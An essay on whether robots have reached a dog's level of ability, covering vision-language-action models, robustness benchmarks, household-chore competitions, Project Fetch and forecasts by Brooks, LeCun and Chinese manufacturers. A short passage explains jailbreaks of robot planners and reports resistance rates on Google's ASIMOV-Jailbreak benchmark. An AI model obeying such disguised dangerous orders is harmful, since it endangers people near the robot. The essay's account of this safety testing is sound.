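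The largest version of RT-2 could also choose only one to three movements a second. Many later models produce a short sequence of movements at once. Some begin with random numbers and adjust them in several passes until they form a smooth motion, using techniques called diffusion and flow matching. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) lists both techniques among the designs now in use.

Google DeepMind's line of these models, Gemini Robotics, began in March 2025. Its paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that a later version scored 0.83 out of 1 on familiar tasks, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.54 when it had to make new movements. Movement was still the weaker point, as it had been for RT-2.

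The more recent versions divide the work much like SayCan. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that talks to people, watches the room and plans the steps, and an action model that turns each step into movement. The planner tracks the robot's progress and can correct a failed step during jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents better video understanding as one of the planner's main advances. A robot needs this to judge whether a step has worked. Unlike SayCan, the planner doesn't have to pick from a fixed list, because the action model accepts instructions in ordinary words.

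In one demonstration, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 was told that a watering can belonged in a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it away. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. Google also showed the planner steering Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. This is the kind of search-and-retrieve errand Rohrer had in mind, though a single demonstration can't show how often the robot succeeds.

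*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the newest release, dated 10 November 2026, as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, and that its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% would count as a 100% improvement, even though the robot would still fail more often than it succeeded.

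Apollo 2 also sorted metal brackets at two working Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success, again by Google's account. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a Chinese news report, explains that the planner tracked the job while the action model controlled the arms and hands. This is good evidence of reliability outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence that the robot can follow orders in plain English, because it was doing one repetitive job. Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

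Google DeepMind claims on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page that the system responds to everyday commands and that users can redirect it in the middle of a job without technical language. The page gives no figures for this.

### Do the models use the words?

A robot can do what someone asked without using the request. Suppose that whenever a bowl and a plate appeared together in training, the order was to put the bowl on the plate. A model could learn to recognise the scene and repeat the movement, and it would score 100% even if the order were removed.

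Researchers have found signs of this in LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They usually test models on the same tasks shown in the training demonstrations, and the best models succeed more than 90% of the time. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) altered the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, these success rates collapsed, in some conditions to zero. Models kept trying to grasp an object after the researchers had replaced it with something irrelevant, and they made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that the high scores mostly reflect memorised routines rather than an understanding of instructions.

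*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models by changing seven things, among them the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the order. Modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30%. The models were most sensitive to the camera angle and the robot's starting position. Rewording the order made little difference, and further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the order altogether. Their tolerance of rewording is therefore not good evidence that they understood English.

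A better test of understanding keeps the scene the same and changes what the order means. If a sponge and a cup are both on the table and the order changes from one to the other, the robot's hand should change direction. One part of LIBERO gives ten different orders in the same scene, so a model has to get some information from the words. But it could succeed by telling ten memorised sentences apart, much as a dog tells "sit" from "down".

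*LIBERO-MOR* measures each model's loss against its own normal score, which shows how fragile the model is but is a poor basis for choosing a robot. Suppose one model falls from 95% to 57% when the researchers change the scene, and another falls from 60% to 54%. The first has lost 40% of its normal score and the second only 10%, but the first still does slightly better in the changed scene.

These results don't prove that all vision-language-action models ignore their instructions. The benchmark is a simulation, and training on a small set of demonstrations may cause a model to ignore them. Gemini Robotics 1.5's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.76 when the instructions were new, which suggests that it used them. But Google ran that test itself, and the score is convincing only if each scene allowed several tasks, so that the robot couldn't pick the right one from the image alone.

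A separate planner solves part of the problem. It can turn "something to wipe up this spill" into "pick up the yellow sponge", which is much easier for an action model to follow. But if the action model has learned to grab whatever is usually on the counter, even a perfect plan won't help.

### Vague orders, impossible orders and dangerous ones

SHRDLU could point out that an order was ambiguous, but SayCan, half a century later, took the highest-scoring step even if another scored almost as high. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a rule for when to ask. A language model scores several possible actions, and the robot keeps all those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using past examples, so that the robot keeps the right action in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. The robot goes ahead if only one action remains and asks the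 person to choose if there are several.

How sure a robot should be before it acts depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose fetching the wrong thing wastes 60 seconds and asking a question takes 5. A robot that is 60% sure can expect to lose 24 seconds by going ahead (0.4 × 60), so it should ask. At 95% it can expect to lose only 3 seconds, so it should go ahead. If the wrong thing is a bottle of bleach, it should ask even at 95%. But a robot that asks about everything soon becomes as much work as one that somebody has to drive, which was the problem Sandia wanted to solve.

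Some orders can't be carried out, such as an order to wipe something when there is nothing in the house to wipe with. In July, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible, ask a person for help when it is uncertain, and refuse unsafe actions. Similarly, dogs look to their owners after failing at an impossible task, although they can't explain the problem.

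Whether an order is dangerous often depends on the scene as well as the words. Wiping up a spill is harmless if the puddle is water but not if it is drain cleaner, so a robot that checks only the wording will miss the danger. People may also disguise a dangerous order with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round an AI system's rules. In November Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a collection of such orders for robots.

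Reports of the results disagree. Infobae and IT之家 both give a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that Google tested as the robot's supervisor, and 82% for the planner released in July. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and says there were 1,500 prompts. Out of that many, Argon would have let through about 8 dangerous orders at the higher rate or 18 at the lower. All these figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

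Even the higher figure would cover only half of what a user needs to know. A fair test also has to report how many safe orders the robot obeys, just as a guide dog trained in intelligent disobedience, or refusing unsafe commands, must still obey safe ones.

### Project Fetch

Plain language can also help people program a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, gave eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The company randomly divided them into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025).

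The teams began by using the manufacturer's hand controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

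Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of this advice, rejected the easiest method and still hadn't connected by lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. That team wrote its steering program faster, but the other team's program was easier to use because it showed live video from the robot.

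One member of the team with Claude also built a controller that let people tell the robot, in ordinary language, to walk forwards, walk backwards or do push-ups. Each order triggered a movement the robot could already make, which is close to what a well-trained dog can do but far short of the general commands Rohrer wanted.

The robot's mistakes came more from its instructions than from its legs. The team with Claude told it to move at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the table until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. The same team trained its detector to find green balls because its ball was green. The detector worked until somebody put the ball on the artificial grass where the robot was supposed to bring it, which was also green.

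The experiment had only two teams, so it can't show how much Claude would help people in general. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have struggled more than most people would. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it admits that the tasks had little practical value.

Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported three trials in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried the programming tasks without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help.

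| | Four tasks that both human teams finished | Those four and one more |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Before the original experiment, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do these tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. The improvement in under a year is very large, and Ilie and colleagues say the company made no special effort to train its models for robotics. But the tasks in the table involve getting data from the robot, steering it, tracking its position and recognising a ball. They don't include making it walk, which the manufacturer had already solved.

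The model still couldn't make the robot fetch. It got the robot behind the ball and had it knock the ball towards the starting point, but without enough control to get it there. A beach ball rolls off course after a clumsy push, and the robot has to detect this and adjust its next push. People using the hand controller learned to do this with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it automatically. Eleven years earlier, Rohrer's simulated puppy had also learned to reach the ball but not to bring it back.

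## Whether robots have reached the level of a dog

Unlike the simulated puppy and the robot dog in Project Fetch, some robots can now bring an object back. Rohrer would have been thrilled to see a robot search for and retrieve an object by about 2016, and one with a dog's intelligence by about 2021. Nobody seems to have tested robots and dogs on the same course, so the best way to judge that hope is to compare recent measurements of robots with what dogs can do, one ability at a time.

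### Fetching a named object

In 2023 a benchmark called HomeRobot divided an errand into four stages: finding a named object, picking it up, finding its destination, and putting it down there. Its makers reported that their robot completed about 20% of such errands in the real world. *MoTo* (2025), which uses the same four stages, helps explain why progress was slow. A conventional navigation program made the robot 6.65 percentage points better at finding the destination but only 0.48 points better at the whole errand, because it didn't check whether the arm could pick up or put down the object from where the robot stopped. Taking the arm into account when choosing the stopping place added 3.52 points.

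OK-Robot, a system from 2024, combined separate programs for recognising objects, moving around and grasping. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *ANCHOR* that it had a success rate of 58.5%. They tried to improve on it using a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with an arm attached. Their program checks the robot's surroundings after every action and shifts its body until the arm can reach the object. If a grasp fails, the robot tries again on the spot before the program makes a new plan.

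Jiang's group ran 60 trials with five kinds of everyday object in a laboratory and a home office that the robot had not seen before. For comparison, they adapted OK-Robot to the same machine.

| Errand (20 trials each) | ANCHOR | Adapted OK-Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object in view and within reach | 85% | 80% |
| Object out of sight | 75% | 55% |
| Object out of sight, and someone moves or hides it during the errand | 55% | 25% |
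| All errands | 71.7% | 53.3% |

The last kind of errand is the most dog-like, because people often move a ball just as a dog gets to it. ANCHOR recovered from 20 of the 28 problems in its trials, such as a slipped grasp or a displaced object. The adapted OK-Robot recovered from none, because it had no way to do so.

These are good results for rooms the robot had never seen, but with 20 trials a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%. Jiang and colleagues also tested their system against their own version of a rival's. They report a 70% success rate at finding the object, yet the robot completed 71.7% of the errands. They may have counted the stages differently from the whole errands, so the totals are safer to rely on than the figures for each stage.

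A robot like this understands the request better than nearly any dog, since most dogs never learn the names of objects. Gifted word learners, the few dogs that do, are a tougher comparison because they chose the right toy at least 80% of the time in their first tests. But the toys were in the next room, and nobody moved them while the dogs were on their way.

### A hundred chores in simulated houses

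Household chores are a harder test because they require more steps. In November 2021, about when Rohrer's ten years ended, Stanford researchers released BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of 100 chores in simulated homes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the “North Star” for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021), the chores were far beyond what autonomous robots could do at the time.

The organisers now run a yearly competition with a simulated two-armed robot that drives around a house. In 2025 the winning team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on 50 chores, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. Five of the 18 entries completed no attempts. The 2026 competition had 100 chores. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, which completed 41.2% of its attempts.

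The organisers measured these scores on house arrangements that the teams had not seen. In 2026, each team made 20 attempts at each chore, 2,000 in all, so luck had little effect on the totals. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) also barred teams from running the same test repeatedly and submitting their best attempts. These safeguards make the scores much more trustworthy than a company's own report of a demonstration.

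The competition ranks teams by a second measure, the Q-score, which gives partial credit for unfinished chores. If the chore is to put three cups on a shelf and the robot manages two, it earns about 0.67 on that attempt. He's team had an average Q-score of 0.615, well above its 41.2% completion rate. Researchers can learn a lot from the partial score, but the owner of the house would still have to finish the chore.

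Systems have improved since 2025, but the two headline figures overstate the gain because the list of chores changed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports a comparison of the ninth-placed 2026 team's systems on the same 50 chores. The team's Q-score rose from 0.260, which was also the winning score in 2025, to 0.371. The team measured the newer score itself.

All the teams also knew the chores in advance. The organisers supplied 200 human demonstrations of each, 20,000 in all, so the competition tests whether a robot can repeat a familiar job in a new arrangement. Even that can be difficult. One chore involves a tray of bacon in a fridge. In all 199 of the demonstrations that the ninth-placed team trained on, the tray was at one height, but in seven of the ten public tests it was about 41 centimetres lower. A dog would easily find the bacon on either shelf, but a robot that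 had only learned where to reach would miss the tray.

The scores also vary greatly from one chore to another, so an average doesn't show whether a robot can do a particular chore. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that its system succeeded in 454 of 1,000 attempts on the public tests. With about ten attempts at each chore, it succeeded at least once on 88 chores and never on the other 12.

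General-purpose AI models can now do some of this work. He and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlled the robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the chores, but its makers ran the test themselves and tried each chore only once. Preparation and the attempt together took an average of more than 400 minutes per chore, compared with about six minutes for the people doing the demonstrations. *RoboHarness* (2026) used a different general-purpose model with tools for selecting and tracking points in the camera image, and a person wrote separate instructions for every chore.

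### Why long jobs fail

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a five-step errand 77% of the time. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the errand only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To complete 95% of five-step errands, it would need to get each step right 99% of the time.

The chores in BEHAVIOR are longer. He and colleagues divided 100 chores into 1,120 stages of roughly 30 seconds each, or about 11 per chore. If all the stages were equally hard and independent, a robot that finished 41% of chores would complete each stage about 92% of the time. To finish 90% of chores, it would have to complete each stage about 99% of the time, failing at about one stage in a hundred instead of eight.

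The stages of a real task are not independent. A robot may pick up a jug successfully but hold it in a way that makes pouring impossible. On the other hand, a robot that notices its mistakes can try again, and ANCHOR gained most from this. When Jiang's group switched off ANCHOR's ability to recover, its success rate fell from 71.7% to 55%.

Dogs seldom need to do 11 different things in the right order. A dog fetching a ball can drop it several times on the way and still bring it back, and a robot needs to be able to do the same.

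### Benjie Holson's robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for humanoid robots and demonstrated them himself. The five events each had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The tasks included opening doors, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Holson thought that robots were getting attention for dancing and sport, while people wanted robots that could do laundry and cook.

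According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson expected the challenges to take years. In the interview itself, he gives a shorter schedule, with some bronze tasks completed in the first month or two, silver and gold tasks in the six months after that, and the hardest in a year to a year and a half. Either way, he was far too cautious. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence, which develops general models for controlling robots, had completed 11 of the 15 challenges.

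Physical Intelligence's own count is a little stricter. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes ten tasks that the company's robot did within the rules. It also describes an eleventh, peeling an orange, which the company did not count because the robot could only do it with a tool. The company also changed some of the set-ups. For example, in Holson's key task a person hands over the key, but the robot picked it up from a table.

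Physical Intelligence started with a vision-language-action model that had already learned from many robots and tasks, then trained it further on each challenge. For most challenges, it collected under nine hours of new data. Holson explains that in this method a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. On average, the trained robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task.

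The company also tried the same training on a model that could process pictures and text but had no earlier training with robots. That model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way on average. This is good evidence that the earlier robot training carried over to new tasks, much as a dog's years among people help it learn a new trick.

### What a video can prove

A video of a robot turning a key proves that its hands, cameras and program can turn a key. That was worth knowing because Holson had chosen several tasks that he thought required a sense of force, and the robot had only cameras.

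Viewers can't tell from a video how often the robot succeeds. If it succeeds 52% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five attempts will go well enough to publish. Even a robot that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of producing a good video in five attempts. Physical Intelligence deserves some credit for publishing its average, because most viewers of the videos would have guessed a much higher figure.

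Holson said the robot might fail even at a task it was trained for if the table, lighting or sock were different, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. An owner who says "turn my socks inside out" needs the robot to handle socks of several sizes in whatever light there is. However, in *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, Penn PAL Lab tried an earlier Physical Intelligence model in a workspace that was new to the model and was "largely impressed".

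No dog could complete any of the 15 challenges, so they are a poor test of whether a robot matches a dog's range of abilities. They do show where robots are weak. A robot can learn a movement that no dog could make but may fail to repeat it when the room changes, while a dog can still fetch its ball after someone has moved the furniture.

### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used Holson's tasks to argue that humanoid robots were nowhere near as skilled with their hands as people are. He and Holson work together at a robot company. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks grants that learning from huge amounts of data has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he points out that engineers in those fields already had good ways to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example,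 had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back, so companies that train robots on videos of people's hands leave out much of the information those hands use.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the experimenters numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

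The experiment partly supports Brooks. Touch clearly makes the job faster and easier, but the woman lit the match with no feeling in her fingertips. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the force in her muscles, while a robot with only cameras has neither kind of feedback.

Holson attributes Physical Intelligence's success to the fact that a wrist camera shows force indirectly. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread squashes, and the model learns what the right amount of squashing looks like. He says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and a simple gripper could do. Brooks's doubts about generalising have held up better than Holson's tasks, because a 52% success rate after training on each task is far from human dexterity.

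Companies that are scaling up robot data instead blame a shortage of data. Physical Intelligence argues that physical skills are hard for machines mainly because the web contains so few examples of them. For instance, people write down how to make a sandwich, but not how hard to press the knife. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, told Reuters that the whole industry had gathered only about 100,000 hours of data, which he called "far from enough". He expects his company to collect tens of millions of hours within two years by putting light sensors on people at work (*ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'*, 2026).

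That would be at least a hundred times as much data. If Holson is right that each step towards generality takes ten times more, it would be enough for two steps, perhaps handling a new table and a new sock. If Brooks is right, more hours of the wrong kind of recording would not help much. The two sides would predict different results from a fairly simple experiment that trains one robot on video alone and another on the same amount of video with touch, then gives both of them objects they have never handled.

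Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, is betting on robot data but partly agrees with Brooks. He said that a robot's hand often seems close to grasping an object but cannot correct the last small error by touch. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) quotes him calling this the biggest bottleneck in the field.

Brooks (2026) still expects slow progress, predicting in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. But he is comparing robots with people, and dogs pick things up with their mouths. A robot could carry a shoe as well as a dog long before it could do something that takes human dexterity, such as lighting a match.

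### Over hills and around furniture

Robots probably come closest to dogs in walking. In a 2022 paper in *Science Robotics*, Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers.

A working dog also has to choose its footing while it searches. A robot that can stay upright on a mountain path might still fail to find a lost rucksack beside it. Jiang and colleagues tested both walking and searching, but on indoor floors, so their success rates don't show how well a robot would do on rubble, where it would have to keep its balance while reaching for the object.

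Homes are also hard for robots to get around because they have steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no laboratory would show a robot able to get around just about any American home before 2026. He predicted an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks says there has been "no lab demonstration" and that both product dates may turn out to be too early. He says the homes in humanoid robot videos have wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them. He knows the problem well because one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

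Some evidence counts against Brooks's verdict. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a model that could control a robot as it cleaned up "an entirely new kitchen or bedroom". ANCHOR also worked in rooms it had never seen. But working in one room is an easier test than working in just about any home, and Jiang's group lists navigation through real clutter as future work. So Brooks's verdict seems right by the standard he set, which includes the stairs. An ordinary healthy dog meets most of that standard without training, though it may knock things over.

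### Learning on the job

Some dogs, known as gifted word learners, can pick up a toy's name while their owner is talking to someone else. Ordinary dogs learn more slowly, but they also learn as they go about their lives, without an engineer collecting data and retraining them.

Most of the robots in this section finish learning before they start work. Physical Intelligence needed hours of recordings for each of Holson's tasks. The team led by He used 200 demonstrations of each chore and about 7,000 hours of processor time to train its main model. The robot did not keep learning during the test, so it would know no more after failing to open a cupboard than it did before.

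Developers are working on this in several ways. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a method for improving its models through reinforcement learning on real tasks, using a robot's own attempts as training data. In March 2026 it added short- and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. Memory can help a robot keep track of which cupboards it has searched, but the company did not claim that this was the same as learning a new skill.

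Some systems adapt without retraining the networks that move the robot. He and colleagues describe a system by Huang and colleagues in which a general AI model chooses among the robot's existing skills and improves its choices from one attempt to the next. It succeeded 43.3% of the time on six selected chores, with ten attempts at each. This is learning on the job, but the robot learns when to use its skills rather than acquiring new ones. A puppy that has never opened a gate, by contrast, can push at it until something works and remember how the next day.

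In 2018, Brooks predicted that there would be no AI system "at the level of a mouse" with an ongoing existence before 2030, meaning one for which no day is a repeat of another. A mouse that finds food behind a cupboard will look there again. By this standard, a robot could beat a mouse at every task in a competition and still fail if it learned nothing from the competition.

### The dates people now give

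Brooks also predicted that a robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" would come no earlier than 2048. He kept that date in his 2026 review, and it is the latest date remaining in his predictions about robots and AI.

Manufacturers give much earlier dates, but for a different milestone. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing told a robot conference in Beijing that the industry was approaching its "ChatGPT moment", which he defined as a robot doing about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, with only spoken or written instructions. Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances* reports that he expected this in two to three years if things went well and in five to ten at the latest. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, another Chinese robot company, predicted something similar by 2028.

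| Forecaster | What would happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | A breakthrough in robot brains | End of 2027, with broad use four or five years later |
| Wang He, Galbot | Robots do 70–80% of everyday tasks without special training | By 2028 |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Robots do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | 2028–2029 at best, 2031–2036 at the latest |
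| Rodney Brooks | An AI system at the level of a mouse, with an ongoing existence | No earlier than 2030 |
| Rodney Brooks | A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |

Wang Xingxing and Brooks could both be right. A robot that puts away the dishes in a stranger's kitchen in 2029 would meet Wang's definition even if nobody grew fond of it. Wang's definition is also easier to check, since someone could list the tasks, choose the homes and count the successes, while people could argue for years about whether a robot meets Brooks's, which depends on how the robot seems.

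The wording of Brooks's prediction protects him too. "No earlier than 2048" is wrong only if such a robot arrives sooner. It stays correct even if none ever arrives, and it doesn't mean he expects one in 2048. He has also left himself some room in scoring products that look like what he predicted but work differently. For example, driverless taxis carry passengers today, but he notes that people in control centres still help the cars when they get stuck. The distinction is reasonable, but it means Brooks partly judges his own record.

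Manufacturers, by contrast, have an incentive to predict an early date, because it helps them raise money. Wang Xingxing spoke the day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai and rose nearly sixfold. To his credit, he also said humanoids were not ready for mass deployment. In a later speech he shortened his estimate to one to three years, which would allow a breakthrough as early as 2027, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026).

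Holson has also shortened his forecast, for the better reason that he saw robots beat his own test. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still allows time between a demonstration and a product. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

### Three verdicts

No robot has reached the level of an ordinary pet dog when judged by its profile of abilities. Robots understand words much better than dogs do, and their best results at walking are impressive. They can find and carry a named object in an unfamiliar room about three times in four. But they have not shown that they can get around an ordinary cluttered home, and they learn very little from a day's work. Few of these tests measure smell. Nearly every dog has the abilities that robots are missing, so a high score for language can't make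 up for lacking them.

Usefulness depends on the job. A robot may already be good enough for someone who mainly needs a few known objects carried around a level building, if a failure every few trips does no harm. The soldiers in Rohrer's project would often do better to fetch things themselves than to use a robot that brings the right thing 55% of the time when something disturbs it. Robot guides also have not passed the full exam for guide dogs.

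More than 85% of the humanoid robots deployed in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC figures reported in Global Times. Even robots that do paid work can rely on remote human help. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, one of its partners praises a newer model partly because it is less tiring for the "remote intervention team". A dog sometimes needs help too, but its handler can usually provide it alone. Robots are as useful as dogs in some narrow tasks, but there is no good evidence that they can take over a trained dog's whole job on unfamiliar ground.

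The impression a robot makes depends on how long people spend with it. Journalists were already comparing a robot arm to a puppy in 2008, before Rohrer gave his interview, so a machine could already seem dog-like in a short demonstration. Brooks asks for a robot that seems attentive and faithful, which takes much longer to judge. An owner would have to live with it, go away for a week and see how it reacted when they returned.

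## Whether dog-level must come before human-level

In November 2026, a mathematician used an AI system to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, although robots still could not get around an ordinary cluttered house as a pet dog does. Rohrer had hoped for a dog-level robot about ten years before he thought human-level AI might arrive. That order seems natural because evolution produced four-legged mammals long before people.

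### The argument from evolution

The argument for Rohrer's order is that perception and movement evolved long before reasoning, and that human reasoning depends on them. On this view, a machine will need the same foundation, so it should acquire perception and movement first.

In his benchmark paper, Rohrer made a cautious version of this argument, concluding only that researchers shouldn't neglect physical tasks. He also thought that raising the standard gradually, as evolution did, might lead researchers to the most fundamental problems first. This advice about where to start leaves open whether someone could reach human-level AI by another route.

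Brooks made a bolder case in papers from around 1990. He pointed out that single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, photosynthetic plants about a billion years later, and the first fish and other vertebrates only about 550 million years ago. Language and expert knowledge came last. Brooks inferred that getting by in a changing world is hard, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do that. His robots reacted directly to what they sensed instead of reasoning about a stored description of the world.

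The timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. About 84% of it had passed before the first vertebrate appeared, and much of that time went into biology that a robot can skip, such as photosynthesis. Every generation also had to survive, so evolution could never have produced an animal that reasoned well but couldn't find food. Engineers don't have this constraint, because they can supply a computer with electricity.

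Another objection is that reasoning may not be a small addition. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed with Brooks that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning. But he argued that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts, and that having them vastly multiplies its abilities. If so, building a very good robot insect would not be most of the work of building a robot person. Brooks himself acknowledged that there was "no a priori guarantee" that complex behaviour would always emerge from simple parts, according to *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective on his work.

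### LeCun's animal ladder

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, is the best-known current defender of the view that dog-level AI must come first. In a post reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he wrote that we will have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI, and that we are nowhere near either. According to The Decoder, his reason is that cats and people share a common foundation.

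LeCun returned to the subject on 22 November 2026, after Elon Musk had called the new mathematical proof a sign that superintelligence had arrived. He answered that we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, "and let's not talk about cats". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection to the comparison of learning speeds, but it also gives some support to the idea that dog-level ability must come before human-level. A teenager learns to drive quickly because of years spent learning how objects move and what people are likely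 to do.

A week later IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, set out his calculation of how much a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes a second pass along the optic nerve:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At about three bytes each, they come to 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

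The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A four-year-old dog has also spent thousands of hours looking at the world, and it can't add. People born blind receive none of this visual data and reason as well as anyone else. They still have hearing, touch and a body that moves, so their case isn't evidence that a mind can do without experience of the world. But it does suggest that counting bytes is the wrong way to measure that experience.

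LeCun's argument about prediction is better. A language model can score every possible next word because the list of words is finite. No such list exists for the next frame of a video, and a program that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry average, as he explained in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His company's programs try to predict a simplified description of the scene instead. If someone drops a bottle, such a program should predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will land. At Brown University (2026), he said a system that can predict the results of its actions can use those predictions to plan.

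If he is right, this would help explain why robots are behind, but it gives no reason to think that other kinds of reasoning can't develop until robots catch up. It is also unclear which animal's level would have to come first. LeCun has named cats and dogs, and in July 2026 he said that no robot understands the physical world even as well as a rat, according to DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente*. He seems to mean an understanding of objects that most mammals share, in which case his argument isn't specific to dogs.

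### Moravec's paradox and the Riemann hypothesis

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that getting a computer to match an adult at reasoning tasks such as board games was much easier than getting it to match a toddler at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution had so long to refine them, while abstract thought is recent and we are not especially good at it.

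Moravec and Brooks started from nearly the same premise, that most of evolution went into developing perception and movement. Brooks concluded that we should build those abilities first. But if those abilities are the hardest to build, we should expect them to arrive last unless researchers put far more effort into them than into everything else.

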